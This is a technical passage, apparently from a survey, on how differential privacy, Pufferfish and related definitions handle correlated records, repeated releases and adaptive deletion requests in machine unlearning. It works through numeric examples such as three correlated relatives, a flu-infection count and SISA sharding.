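For yes-or-no records, they find the exact worst case if the prior is *positively affiliated*. This means that learning that one person has the trait never makes it less likely that another does, whatever the observer knows about everyone else. The three relatives meet this condition. If the deleted person's record no longer affects the release and each relative's record has DP at ε, the formula becomes

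ν = 3 · ln[(0.9 + 0.1·e^(−ε)) / (0.1 + 0.9·e^(−ε))].

At ε = 0.5, ν is about 1.19, so an observer who starts 50% sure can become at most 77% sure. Group privacy, which ignores how strong the correlation is, gave a limit of 82%. A count with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε reaches the 77% limit whenever the published number is 3 or more. As ε grows, ν approaches ln 729, the leakage from publishing the exact count.

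Their more general theorem uses the influence of one record on another. Let γ_ij be the influence of record j on record i, defined by

e^(2γ_ij) = max Pr[x_i ∈ A | y] / Pr[x_i ∈ A | y′],

where A is any set of values, and y and y′ are two versions of all the other records that differ only in record j. The influence is half the largest log ratio. If the influences on each record add up to at most 1 − τ, for some τ above zero, then every ε-DP release satisfies

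ν ≤ 2ε/τ.

The number of correlated records does not appear in this bound. If 1,000 acquaintances each have a small influence on a person's record, and the total influence on any record is at most 0.5, then ν is at most 4ε. Group privacy would give a bound of more than 1,000ε. As the total approaches 1, the bound grows without limit. Ghosh and Kleinberg use a family tree to show that the leakage itself can grow in proportion to ε/τ.

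The theorem gives no guarantee for close relatives. With a matching probability of 0.9, the deleted person's trait has an influence of ½·ln 9, or about 1.1, on each relative's record, which already exceeds the limit. If the matching probability were 0.55, the largest total influence would be 0.36 and the theorem would give ν ≤ 3.1ε. A sharper version with a separate DP parameter for each record gives ν ≤ 0.75ε, because the deleted record no longer affects the release. The condition is therefore better suited to diffuse correlations across a population than to strong ones within a family.

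### Coupled-worlds privacy

Bassily, Groce and colleagues, in *Coupled-Worlds Privacy* (2013), start from the defenders' premise that learning a general fact about a population is not a privacy violation. They therefore compare the release with one that someone could have made from "scrubbed" data. A function priv picks out the information to protect, and a function alt produces the scrubbed dataset, for example by removing one person's record. M meets the definition if there is a procedure Sim, called a *simulator*, that sees only alt(X) and produces nearly the same releases. For every θ in Θ, every possible value v of priv(X) and every W,

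Pr[M(X) ∈ W | priv(X) = v, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Sim(alt(X)) ∈ W | priv(X) = v, θ] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The full definition also conditions on anything else the observer knows. The secret has the same value v on both sides, whereas in Pufferfish it has two different values.

Bassily and colleagues illustrate the difference between Pufferfish and coupled-worlds privacy with a population whose records are all close to +1 or all close to −1, each with probability 1/2. An operator publishes which value the records are close to. This release fails Pufferfish because it reveals every record's approximate value, but it passes coupled-worlds privacy because the data without any one person's record would give the same answer. If the observer already knew the answer, the release would also pass Pufferfish. A Pufferfish prior class containing only well-informed observers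 can therefore leave less informed ones unprotected.

When alt removes one person's record and Θ contains every distribution, coupled-worlds privacy is equivalent to DP. Allowing every distribution makes Pufferfish useless, but not coupled-worlds privacy, because coupled-worlds privacy does not count what the other records imply about that person. A narrower Θ can permit releases without noise. Bassily and colleagues prove that an exact sum satisfies the definition if the records are independent and spread over a bounded range. The required δ shrinks exponentially with the number of records the observer does not know, so a large company might publish its users' exact average income.

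An unlearning certificate is a coupled-worlds guarantee in which priv returns the deleted records, alt removes them, and the simulator retrains on what remains, adding any noise included in the certificate's reference. The certificate's inequality holds for every fixed dataset, so it also holds on average under any prior, however the records are correlated. But the simulator can retrain on the relatives' records, so its output may still reveal the secret.

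One remedy is to remove related records too. Bassily and colleagues describe a study of several schools in which priv returns one student's record and alt removes that student's whole school. An operator could treat a family the same way. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a case in which this removes too much. If one person with an infectious disease could have infected everyone else, only an empty dataset is free of that person's influence, and a release that must resemble one made from no data is useless.

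Song, Wang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data*, object to comparing worlds with and without a single person. In their example, workplaces and schools decide whether their members take part in a flu survey. Hiding Alice's participation does little for her, since she had no say in it and her colleagues' infections are evidence about hers. The objection about choice is weaker for deletion, because the person has asked for one record to be deleted, but other people's records still contain evidence about that person. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a doctoral thesis, finds that correlation has undesirable consequences in both the single-record version of coupled-worlds privacy and *noiseless privacy*, a definition related to Pufferfish that relies on the observer's uncertainty instead of noise. It proposes a causal definition to fix them.

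### The exact count under each definition

The definitions differ on whether releasing the exact count of relatives who have the trait is private. In the table, the secret is the deleted person's trait, and the last column gives the smallest ε at which the count satisfies each definition with δ = 0. If the relatives' traits were secret too, the count would fail every definition at any ε, because a count of 3 reveals that all three have the trait.

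| Definition | Observer | Correlations assumed | Smallest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP, or Pufferfish with independent records | Has any beliefs about each person separately | None | 0 |
| Pufferfish with the family prior | Knows how often relatives match, but not their traits | Each relative matches with probability 0.9 | 6.6 |
| Bayesian DP | Knows how often relatives match, and any set of their traits | The same | 6.6 |
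| Dependent DP | Knows how the four records depend on each other | Up to four dependent records | None as written; 6.6 with averaging |
| Inferential privacy | Knows how often relatives match, but not their traits | Each relative matches with probability 0.9 | 6.6 (as ν) |
| Coupled-worlds, scrubbing the deleted record | Has any beliefs | Any | 0 |
| Coupled-worlds, scrubbing the whole family | Knows how often relatives match, but not their traits | Each relative matches with probability 0.9 | 3.3 |

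The figure of 6.6 is ln 729. With the whole family scrubbed, the simulator has no relevant data, so it must use the same distribution of counts for both values of the secret. The true probabilities of a count of 3 differ by a factor of 729, so the simulator's probability can at best be within a factor of 27 of each, and ln 27 is 3.3. The observer's odds can still shift by a factor of up to 729. A coupled-worlds guarantee at ε therefore allows twice the leakage of a Pufferfish guarantee at the same ε, even when the scrubbed data reveal nothing.

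At an ε of 0.5, the exact count passes only if the definition assumes independent records or leaves the relatives' records in the comparison.

### Choosing the priors, and getting them wrong

A prior class must be wide enough to include real observers, but one that is too wide requires so much noise that the release is useless. Kifer and Machanavajjhala warn especially against using a single prior. Suppose an operator is certain that each of 1,000 people has a habit with probability 1/2, independently of the others. At ε = 0.5, their algorithm for this prior can publish the exact count, labelled as exact, when it is between about 378 and 622. An observer who knows 999 of the records can then work out the last one. They add that an operator this sure of the distribution might as well publish the distribution instead of the data.

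Their alternative, *hedging privacy*, protects against many observers but not those whose beliefs fit the data badly. The operator chooses a preferred distribution f* and a small weight α, such as 0.001. For every other distribution f, the prior class contains a mixture that gives weight 1 − α to f and α to f*. If f fits the data at least as well as f*, the mixture is almost the same as f, and the definition gives meaningful protection against an observer who believes f. If f fits the data far worse, f* dominates the mixture despite its small weight. For instance, if 50 of 100 people have the habit, a belief that each has it with probability 0.1 makes the data about 10²² times less likely than a belief in 0.5. Hedging privacy corrects for a wrong belief about how common the habit is, but it does not help with kinship, since both f and f* draw people's records independently.

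Song and colleagues prove how much protection remains when an observer's prior lies outside Θ. For each secret, compare the probabilities that the observer and a prior in Θ give to each dataset in which the secret is true. Let Δ be the largest log ratio between them, in either direction, for the prior in Θ that comes closest. An ε-Pufferfish release then has a leakage of at most

ε + 2Δ

for this observer. The reason is the same averaging as in the two-sided bound for unlearning. Replacing one prior with the other changes the probability of any release by at most a factor of e^Δ for each secret, and the leakage compares two secrets. The priors have to be close after conditioning on each secret, because conditioning can widen a gap. In an example that Song and colleagues give, it increases the largest ratio from 90 to 91.

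The bound can be weak even for a modest mistake. Suppose the operator assumes that each relative matches the deleted person with probability 0.8, while the observer correctly believes 0.9. The two priors differ most when none of the three relatives match, which has probability 0.008 under the operator's prior and 0.001 under the observer's. So Δ is ln 8, and a release designed for ε = 0.5 guarantees only that the odds shift by a factor of at most about 106. A particular release may do much better than this bound. If the operator adds just enough Laplace noise to the count to keep the shift below a factor of 1.65 at a matching probability of 0.8, the largest shift at 0.9 is a factor of 1.95.

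A missed duplicate is worse, because the operator's prior allows the two copies to differ and the observer's does not. Δ is then infinite, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Dependent DP has a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues summarise the link between two records in a *dependence coefficient* between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues point out that an operator who only partly knows the correlations may set the coefficient too high or too low. Mittal and colleagues note that the guarantee still holds if it is too high, and leave underestimates as an open problem. They also consider only pairs of records, which can miss a joint dependence. Suppose two other people each answered yes or no to a question, independently and with equal probability, and the deleted record contains whether their answers match. The two answers together determine the deleted record, although neither alone gives any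 information about it.

An operator can assume a limit on the strength of correlations without specifying them exactly. Ghosh and Kleinberg prove that setting ε = τν/2 guarantees ν-inferential privacy under every prior whose total influence on each record is at most 1 − τ. Bai and colleagues also allow for misspecified priors when they convert a DP parameter into a Pufferfish one. Both approaches still require an assumption, and Ghosh and Kleinberg's theorem does not cover the missed duplicate or the three relatives because it requires total influence below 1.

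Applying DP to the retained records avoids this dependence on the prior. The limit of e^(3ε) for three relatives holds however closely their records match, and a duplicate the operator missed can shift the odds by at most e^ε.

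## What do those definitions cost, and do they survive repeated releases?

A guarantee that accounts for correlations has to hide the joint effect of many records, so it usually requires more noise than differential privacy (DP). Repeated releases are a harder problem because every deletion produces a new model, observers can keep the old ones, and two releases that each reveal nothing about a secret can reveal it when combined.

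### How far a secret moves a statistic

DP scales noise to the most that one record can change a statistic. Pufferfish compares what an observer would see under two values of a secret. When records are correlated, the secret also changes the probabilities of other people's records, so the noise has to hide the difference between the statistic's distributions under the two values.

The *Wasserstein mechanism* of Song and colleagues was the first method that worked for any Pufferfish prior class. It finds the way of moving probability to turn one of the two distributions into the other that makes the longest move as short as possible, and W is the length of that move. Laplace noise of scale W/ε is enough, because shifting a Laplace distribution of that scale by up to W changes its density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε.

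In one example, four people can infect one another with flu, and an operator publishes the number of cases. The secret is whether a particular person is infected.

| Number of cases | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if the person is healthy | 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Probability if the person is infected | 0 | 0.075 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.2 |

To turn the first row into the second, a probability of 0.2 has to move away from zero cases. Only 0.075 of it can move to one case, so the other 0.125 must move to two cases. No probability has to move further than that, so W is 2 and the noise has scale 2/ε. Group privacy, which hides a change in all four records at once, needs noise of scale 4/ε. Song and colleagues prove that their mechanism never needs more noise than group privacy.

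The Wasserstein mechanism may need as much noise as group privacy. For the count of three relatives who each match the deleted person with probability 0.9, much of the probability must move from 0 to 3. W is therefore 3, and at ε = 0.5 the noise has scale 6, exactly as under group privacy. Ghosh and Kleinberg's formula for the exact worst case shows that a scale of 4.8 would be enough. The Wasserstein mechanism adds more because it sets the noise by the longest move, however little probability moves that far.

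*Noise Reduction for Pufferfish Privacy* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) averages over the moves instead. This keeps the same guarantee and would reduce the noise scale for the relatives to about 5.2. The paper reports that data utility improved by 47% to 87% on three real datasets.

Other work reduces the noise by weakening the guarantee. In *Rényi Pufferfish Privacy*, Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2023) limit a kind of average of the shift in the odds, where the order α sets how heavily large shifts count. Some releases can then shift the odds by more than a factor of e^ε. Ding, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *α-Wasserstein Mechanism for Rényi Pufferfish Privacy*, fit the noise to this weaker guarantee and need considerably less of it. For example, the standard conversion turns a Rényi guarantee with α = 10 and ε = 0.5 into an ordinary guarantee with ε of about 1.8 and δ = 0.00001.

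### Screening off distant records

Computing W requires the distribution of the statistic under every prior and every value of the secret, which can be impractical for a large dataset. Song and colleagues' second method, the *Markov Quilt mechanism*, avoids this when each record depends directly on only a few others. The simplest case is a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which each record depends on earlier records only through the one just before it.

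Suppose a tracker records whether a patient is resting or active at three successive moments. A resting patient is still resting at the next moment with probability 0.9, and an active patient is still active with probability 0.6. The patient starts at rest with probability 0.8. The operator wants to publish the number of active moments but hide the patient's state at the second moment.

First, one picks boundary records, called a *quilt*, that separate the secret's record and its neighbours from the rest of the chain. Anyone who knows the boundary records learns nothing more about the secret from the records beyond them. Next, one measures the secret's influence on the boundary. The patient is active at the third moment with probability 0.6 if active at the second, and 0.1 if resting, so the influence on the third record is ln 6, or about 1.8. (This is the full log ratio, without the factor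 of one half in Ghosh and Kleinberg's definition.) The noise for a count then has scale

(number of nearby records) / (ε − influence on the boundary),

where the nearby records include the secret's own. The boundary can shift the odds by at most its influence, and the noise uses what remains of ε to hide the nearby records.

| Boundary | Influence | Nearby records | Noise at ε = 10 | Noise at ε = 1 |
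|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 0.30 | 3 |
| First or third record | 1.8 | 2 | 0.24 | Not possible |
| First and third records | 3.6 | 1 | 0.16 | Not possible |

For each record, the mechanism finds the quilt that needs the least noise, then it uses the largest of these noise scales. At ε = 10 the first and third records need a scale of only 0.12 each, so a scale of 0.16 protects all three. But an ε of 10 is a very weak guarantee. At ε = 1 the neighbours' influence exceeds ε, so only the empty quilt can be used, which amounts to group privacy over the whole chain.

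Longer chains need less noise relative to their length, because influence fades with distance. Song and colleagues work through a chain of 100 records whose prior class contains the same transition probabilities and one alternative. At ε = 1, the hardest record to protect has a boundary five steps away on each side and nine nearby records. The noise has scale 13, compared with 100 for group privacy and 1 for DP that ignores the correlations. A typical error of 13 makes a count out of 100 not very useful, but the noise stops growing as the chain gets longer, so the same error would hardly matter in a count out of 10,000.

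### Activity and electricity records

Song and colleagues tested the mechanism on activity data from 40 cyclists, 16 older women and 36 overweight women, with more than 9,000 observations per person on average. They published the share of time each person spent in each of four activities, and the share of time one household's electricity use was at each of 51 levels, based on about a million readings. The error in the table is the sum of the absolute differences between the published and true shares, at ε = 1. The quick version of the mechanism uses an upper bound on influence instead of computing it exactly.

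| Data | Group privacy | Markov Quilt, quick | Markov Quilt, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists, individually | 2.32 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Older women, individually | 1.79 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Overweight women, individually | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Household electricity | 102.9 | 0.061 | 0.019 |

Two true sets of shares can differ by at most 2, so group privacy gives no usable bound for the cyclists or the household. Ghosh and Kleinberg's method did not apply to either dataset because the total influence exceeded the method's limit.

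Song and colleagues worked under favourable conditions. For each group, they used a single prior, a Markov chain estimated from the same data they were protecting. The guarantee therefore covers an observer with exactly those beliefs, and it does not cover what the choice of noise reveals about the data. They also treated any gap of more than ten minutes in the activity data as the start of a new, unrelated chain, although someone who was sedentary before an eleven-minute gap may well be sedentary after it.

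### Two harmless releases that expose a dataset

DP has a simple rule for repeated releases, called *linear composition*. If one release has parameter ε₁ and another has ε₂, the two together have at most ε₁ + ε₂. The proof fixes the dataset, so that the two releases depend only on separate random choices and their probabilities multiply. Pufferfish averages over all the datasets x that an observer considers possible given the secret:

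Pr[w₁, w₂ | s] = Σ_x Pr[x | s] · Pr[w₁ | x] · Pr[w₂ | x].

The joint probability of releases w₁ and w₂ given s is generally not the product of Pr[w₁ | s] and Pr[w₂ | s], because both releases carry information about the same unknown dataset. In *Differential Confounding Privacy and Inverse Composition*, Zhang, Malin and colleagues (2024) prove that for an (ε, δ) definition of this type, ε and δ do not generally add across releases, even when the releases use independent noise.

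Bai and colleagues show how badly this can fail. Their procedure publishes the real dataset alongside a decoy. It draws the decoy from the prior, restricted to datasets in which the secret is false if it is true of the real dataset, and true if it is false. It then puts the dataset in which the secret is true first, whichever one is real.

One pair reveals nothing about the secret. When the secret is true, the probability of publishing the pair (x₁, x₂) is the probability that x₁ is the real dataset times the probability of drawing x₂ as the decoy:

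Pr[x₁ | s true] · Pr[x₂ | s false].

When the secret is false, x₂ is real and x₁ is the decoy, and the product is the same. The observer's odds do not change, so the procedure satisfies Pufferfish with ε = 0. But if it runs again on the same data, the real dataset stays the same and the decoy usually changes, which reveals the complete dataset to the observer. If no dataset has a prior probability above 1 in 1,000 given either value of the secret, the second run exposes the real one at least 99.9% of the time.

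This procedure requires knowing whether the secret is true, but a model retrained after a deletion has no access to the deleted record. A variant that is not in Bai and colleagues' work removes this requirement. In the family with three relatives, it uses only the relatives' traits. It publishes the real traits together with a decoy in which most relatives lack the trait if most really have it, and vice versa. It picks each possible decoy with probability proportional to the difference between that decoy's probabilities under the two values of the secret. Either half of a published pair could be the real one, and the pair is equally likely under both values of the secret, so one release leaves the odds about the deleted person unchanged. A second release exposes the relatives' traits 39% of the time, and when it does, the odds shift by a factor of 729 if all three have the trait.

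Protecting more secrets does not prevent this kind of failure. Suppose three unrelated people each have a trait with probability 1/2, and every person's trait is a secret. Each run of a procedure publishes one of two answers, chosen at random: whether the second and third people each match the first, or whether the number of people with the trait is odd. Neither answer alone changes the probability that any particular person has the trait, but together they reveal all three people's traits. For example, if everyone matches and the number is odd, all three have the trait. An observer needs three runs on average to see both answers.

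Adding similar priors to the class does not help either. Suppose the secret is whether a patient has cancer, and every prior in the class puts the share of women between 40% and 60%, both among patients with cancer and among those without. A procedure publishes two descriptions, such as "woman with cancer" and "man without cancer". One is true, and the other has the opposite diagnosis and a sex chosen at random for each release. A single release can shift the odds of cancer by a factor of at most 1.5. If a second release differs from the first, the description that appears in both is the true one.

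These procedures are contrived, but they satisfy Pufferfish, so an operator who has checked only that each release satisfies that definition cannot rule out a similar failure.

### What linear composition requires

Bai and colleagues then ask what a set of procedures must satisfy for their Pufferfish parameters to add up. Take any dataset x with one value of the secret, and let x₁, x₂, … be the datasets with the other value. There must be weights β₁, β₂, …, none negative and with a sum of 1, such that for every procedure M in the set and every release w,

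Pr[M(x) = w] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x₁) = w]^β₁ · Pr[M(x₂) = w]^β₂ · …

The right-hand side is e^ε times a weighted geometric mean. It no longer contains averages over the prior because, after many runs, the datasets that best explain the releases dominate those averages, and their prior probabilities stop mattering.

The decoy procedure violates this condition. If x is real, the procedure can publish x with decoy x₁ or x with decoy x₂. Among the datasets with the other value of the secret, only x₁ could have produced the first pair, so all the weight must be on x₁, or the right-hand side is zero. The second pair requires all the weight to be on x₂, so no single weighting works for both pairs.

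A usable definition should also survive post-processing, since an operator cannot stop people from working on a release. Bai and colleagues prove that a set of these conditions, with redundant ones removed, survives post-processing only if each puts all its weight on one dataset x′. The condition is then

Pr[M(x) = w] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) = w],

which is the DP inequality, although x and x′ may differ in more than one record. The results cover finitely many datasets and releases with δ = 0. Bai and colleagues conjecture that similar ones hold for the (ε, δ) and Rényi versions.

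The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A procedure that never sees the deleted record treats two datasets that differ only in that record identically, so it meets the inequality with ε = 0. The variant with the three relatives also meets it with ε = 0, yet its second release can shift the odds by a factor of 729. Its leakage can never exceed ln 729 however often it runs, because the relatives' records imply no more than that, but this limit is too high to protect the deleted person. Protection across releases has to come from limiting what each release reveals about the retained records.

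### The influence curve

Such a limit is available from ordinary DP, and Bai and colleagues' *influence curve* converts it into a Pufferfish guarantee. For a given b, one sets aside the b entries of the dataset most closely tied to the secret, normally including the secret's own. The curve's value a(b) bounds the log ratio by which the secret can shift the probability of all the other entries taken together. If a procedure has DP parameter ε_DP for each entry, it satisfies Pufferfish with

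ε = b·ε_DP + a(b)

for any choice of b. The first term is group privacy for the b closest entries, and the second pays for whatever correlation is left. The Markov Quilt mechanism is a special case that allows only Laplace noise and certain kinds of prior.

For the three relatives, setting aside the deleted record and two of the relatives leaves a(3) = ln 9, or about 2.2, and setting aside all four records leaves zero. If ε_DP is 2.2 or less, setting aside all four is best, so the curve offers no improvement on group privacy. The curve does help where correlation fades, as in a long chain with the tracker's transition probabilities, where a(1) is 3.6, a(3) is 2.0 and a(9) is 0.3. To reach ε = 1 in that chain, the best choice is b = 9, which requires an ε_DP of about 0.078 and noise of scale 13 for a count.

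Because the same correlations are behind every release, a(b) is counted only once in the total. Ten releases that each satisfy ε = 1 in this way therefore satisfy about 7.3 together, not 10. Adding up the DP parameters first and then converting the total gives an even tighter bound, because b can then be changed. The total ε_DP is 0.78, which converts to an ε of about 4.3 with b = 3. Staying within ε = 1 over all ten releases would take ten times the noise in each.

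Song and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Composition Properties of Inferential Privacy for Time-Series Data*, proved that the Markov Quilt mechanism composes linearly on Markov chains. They also considered releases from separate parts of a chain. Under DP, the privacy losses from such releases do not add up, because each record affects only one release. With correlated records, each part is evidence about the other, and the combined loss is the larger of the two losses plus a correction that depends on the distance between the parts. An operator who trains separate models on separate groups of people therefore cannot assess each model on its own if relatives are in different groups.

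The freedom to use any DP procedure can make answers much more accurate. Bai and colleagues took location check-ins from Foursquare, fitted a Markov chain to 400 days of data, and used another 100 days to find the three most visited kinds of place in each country. Their method used the *exponential mechanism*, which picks an answer at random but strongly favours those with high counts. At ε = 1, it picked the most visited kind of place 88.5% of the time, compared with 46.4% for the Markov Quilt mechanism. They attribute the gain to using a DP procedure that suits the question. There may be no such gain for averages, which the Markov Quilt mechanism was designed for.

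### When the prior is wrong

An operator who is unsure of the prior can raise the curve a(b) to allow for error. If the assumed probabilities of the remaining entries may be off by 20% in either direction, the curve rises by ln(1.2/0.8), about 0.4. That uses up most of the allowance at ε = 0.5, where accuracy for the top place in the Foursquare test fell from 79.0% to 42.4%. At ε = 1, it fell only from 88.5% to 81.8%.

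The 20% applies to the joint probability of all the remaining entries, where small errors accumulate. An error of 1% in each of 100 factors can make their product 2.7 times its true value. Errors cancel when they are the same for both values of the secret, but Bai and colleagues' correction does not make use of this.

If the operator assumes the wrong curve, ε rises by at most the gap between the true and assumed curves at the chosen b. Suppose the tracker's patient stays active with probability 0.8 instead of the assumed 0.6. At b = 9 the true curve is at 0.95 instead of 0.30, so a release meant to satisfy ε = 1 satisfies about 1.65. An overlooked copy of the secret record, stored outside the chain, does less harm, because setting the copy aside as a tenth entry raises ε only from 1 to about 1.08. For Pufferfish without DP, Song and colleagues' bound for a wrong prior gives no guarantee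 when a duplicate is missed.

### A budget for a series of deletions

Suppose an operator retrains after every deletion request and publishes each model, while the three relatives' records stay in the data. If every model has DP with ε = 0.1 for each record, the first model published after the deletion can raise an observer's belief about the deleted person from 50% to at most 56%. After ten models, the total ε for each relative's record is 1, and the limit rises to 91%. Keeping the limit at 77% after ten models would require ε = 0.05 for each model. These totals assume that deletion requests don't depend on anyone's records, and they must also include any models published before the deletion.

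An unlearning certificate cannot supply this budget. It does not limit what a model reveals about the relatives, so there are no limits to add up across deletions. A joint analysis of all the releases could replace the addition, and Pierquin and colleagues analyse repeated noisy steps this way. *Sliced Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) extends such guarantees to model training with clipped gradients. But a joint analysis requires knowing what the releases will be, and nobody knows in advance how many people will ask for deletion.

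The operator can make the budget last longer by processing requests in batches, since releasing one new model after ten deletions uses the relatives' budget once instead of ten times. But people then wait longer for their deletions, and the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay". Once the budget is used up, the operator can still withdraw the current model, but any new one trained on the relatives' records would exceed the promised limit. To keep the promise, the operator would have to exclude those records from training too.

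## Can deletion requests themselves make records correlated?

Deletion requests can make independently collected records dependent if people decide whether to delete their own records after seeing what a model reveals about someone else's. The budget for a series of deletions rests on the assumption that requests don't depend on anyone's records, so it doesn't cover this case. Without that assumption, a record can affect who else deletes their data, and the retained data then carry information about that record even after it is deleted.

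In an example from Chourasia and Shah, a published model exposes a person, and many members of that person's group then ask for deletion. Suppose the group is a patients' association with about 1,000 members in the data. If the exposed person belongs to it, 10% of the members ask for deletion, and otherwise 2% do. The exposed person's record is then deleted too, and the operator retrains. An observer who sees only the new model would expect it to reflect about 900 members in the first case and 980 in the second. If the observer's estimate of the original number has a standard deviation of about 50, finding 900 multiplies the odds that the person belonged by 3.6, which raises an even chance to 78%.

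Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, describe two ways in which real requests depend on something other than a person's own record. Requests are *adaptive* when they depend on the model's behavior, as when someone asks for deletion only after an updated language model repeats her personal information. Requests are *collective* when people act on knowledge of one another's records, as when a guild of romance authors votes to withdraw all its members' books. Cianfarani and Cohen also cite an experiment by Carlini and colleagues in which removing the records most vulnerable to membership inference made other records more vulnerable, so one round of deletions can give more people a reason to request deletion. Definitions that assume non-adaptive requests are still popular.

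### Requests that depend on the training run

Adaptive requests, which people choose after seeing a published model, can invalidate the certificate. The model may reveal random choices made in training, and the usual proofs assume that requests are independent of those choices. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows this for SISA, a popular method that splits the training data at random into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. To delete a record, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it. If people choose their deletions without looking at the models, the result has exactly the distribution that full retraining would give.

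Suppose every record appears twice in the data, there are three shards, and each model only memorises, giving the right label for records in its own shard and a blank for all others. The vote is right whenever the two copies of a record fall into different shards, which happens about two-thirds of the time. If everyone whose record the vote gets right then asks for deletion, the only records left are those with both copies in one shard, and the vote is wrong on all of them. Retraining would reshuffle the records and get about two-thirds of them right. With 100 pairs left, the chance that a retrained ensemble would also get every one wrong is about 2 in 10⁴⁸, so the distributions of the two ensembles are not close for any reasonable ε and δ.

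*Adaptive unlearning* requires the guarantee to hold for such requests too. Gupta and colleagues represent the people by an *update requester*, an arbitrary rule that picks each request using everything published so far. Let D_t be the data after t requests, and s_t whatever else the operator has stored. For every rule and every step t, with probability at least 1 − γ over the requests u₁, …, u_t, every set W of models must satisfy

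Pr[R(D_{t−1}, u_t, s_{t−1}) ∈ W | u₁, …, u_t] ≤ e^α · Pr[A(D_t) ∈ W] + β.

Here α and β correspond to ε and δ. The inequality is one-sided because Gupta and colleagues do not mind if a model makes an observer more confident that the operator retrained.

Gupta and colleagues also prove that a non-adaptive guarantee becomes an adaptive one if everything the operator publishes is differentially private with respect to the algorithm's random choices, such as the assignment of records to shards. People's requests depend on those choices only through what the operator publishes, so, by the post-processing property of differential privacy, the requests also reveal little about them. One can therefore analyze the algorithm as if it drew its random choices afresh after receiving the requests, which is the non-adaptive case, with slightly weaker α, β and γ. In most realistic settings, though, the theorem's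 constants are too large to give useful parameters, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments are more encouraging, since modest noise in training was enough to defeat their attack on SISA on three sets of small images, although that was far too little noise for the theorem to apply.

Algorithms that use no randomness, or draw it only after a request arrives, need no such repair, because people's requests cannot react to anything that would invalidate the comparison with retraining. An operator who retrains a deterministic algorithm from scratch after every request therefore has an adaptive certificate with ε = δ = 0.

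### A sum that reveals a deleted value

Chourasia and Shah show that even this perfect certificate can fail to protect the deleted record. In their example, records take values in {−2, −1, 1, 2}, and the operator publishes the exact sum. The data contain −2, 2 and a third record that is either −1 or 1. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative value asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive value does. The operator then publishes the exact sum of the remaining records.

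| | Third record is −1 | Third record is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial data | −2, −1, 2 | −2, 1, 2 |
| Published sum | −1 | 1 |
| Deleted records | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |
| Sum after deletion | 2 | −2 |

An observer who knows how people react can determine the third record from the last row without seeing the first sum or the requests. This is possible even though that record is no longer in the data in either case and the final sum is exactly what retraining gives. Λ* is infinite in the two-sided bound, as it was for a duplicate, even if the three records were originally independent.

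The inference cannot be excused here on the grounds that the person's own record did not cause it, because changing the third record changes the first sum, which changes who leaves and therefore what remains. The usual certificate does not capture this effect because it takes the set of deleted records as given and requires only that the output match retraining on the rest.

Chourasia and Shah turn the example into a theorem about medians. The operator publishes the exact median of an odd number of distinct values and recomputes it after every request, so the adaptive certificate again holds with ε = δ = 0. Each request replaces one record with another, so the dataset stays the same size. Suppose the values are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and a requester who has seen the median, 40, replaces both the 20 and the 60 with 40. The person with the original 40 then replaces it with 90. The data are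 now 40, 30, 90, 50 and 40, and the median is still 40.

In general, the deleted value survives as the median once the requester has replaced at least one record below it and one above it. If the requester picks records at random and the owner of the median leaves at step i, an observer who sees only the next release learns the deleted value with probability at least

1 − (1/2)^(i−3).

For i = 10, that is 99.2%. The theorem allows the adversary to design the requester's rule, and that rule writes copies of the secret into the data, which an ordinary crowd would not do. The theorem shows that the certificate guarantees nothing in the worst case. If requesters react in ordinary ways, the leak may be closer to the strength of the patients' association than to certainty.

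### A leak through stored statistics

Deleted data can also leak without adaptive requests. Many unlearning methods store intermediate results to speed up later deletions, and these results can retain traces of deleted records. The certificate limits what each new release reveals, but an observer who collects many releases may learn more.

Chourasia and Shah construct a procedure that publishes how many records have some property, with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. It also secretly counts the deleted records that had the property, divides that count by the number of requests so far, and adds the result to each published count. The addition is never more than 1, so each release is ε-indistinguishable from the noisy count without it. But a deleted record that had the property still shifts every later release, by 1/j at step j. In the worst case, release j adds ε/j to the leakage, and the total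 grows without limit.

Chourasia and Shah conclude that an observer of enough releases can correctly identify the deleted record. Their construction does not quite support this, because the total evidence is infinite only for extremely unlikely sequences of releases. The evidence from a typical release shrinks in proportion to 1/j², so its sum is finite. At ε = 0.5, an observer who starts at even odds and sees every release after the first deletion would guess right at most about 65% of the time.

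A small change makes their conclusion true. Suppose the procedure stores the first deleted record's property as a 0 or 1 and adds that number to every later count. Each release is still within ε of one without this shift, but the shift no longer fades, so averaging the releases removes the noise and leaves the shift. At ε = 0.5, an observer who knows the true count of the retained records would identify the deleted value about 96% of the time after 100 releases. Chourasia and Shah's remedy is to forbid hidden state, so the next model can depend only on the current data, the request and the last published model.

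### Comparing with a variable that never saw the record

Chourasia and Shah also replace retraining as the standard of comparison, because under adaptive requests the retained data may already encode the deleted record. Their definition, *data deletion*, allows any comparison variable that contains no information about that record.

Suppose request u_i replaces a target record, and let D₀* be the initial data with that replacement already made. For every requester's rule and every step i, there must be a randomised procedure π such that, for all initial data,

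R_q( Ā(D_{i−1}, u_i, Θ_{i−1}) ‖ π(D₀*) ) ≤ ε,

where Θ_{i−1} is the previous model. R_q is the *Rényi divergence* of order q, a number greater than 1:

R_q(P ‖ Q) = (1/(q − 1)) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^q].

It is zero when P and Q are the same. The procedure π may depend on the requester's rule, but it never receives the target record or any request that the record influenced. For the exact sums, the final output is 2 or −2 depending on the record, so no single π can be close to both.

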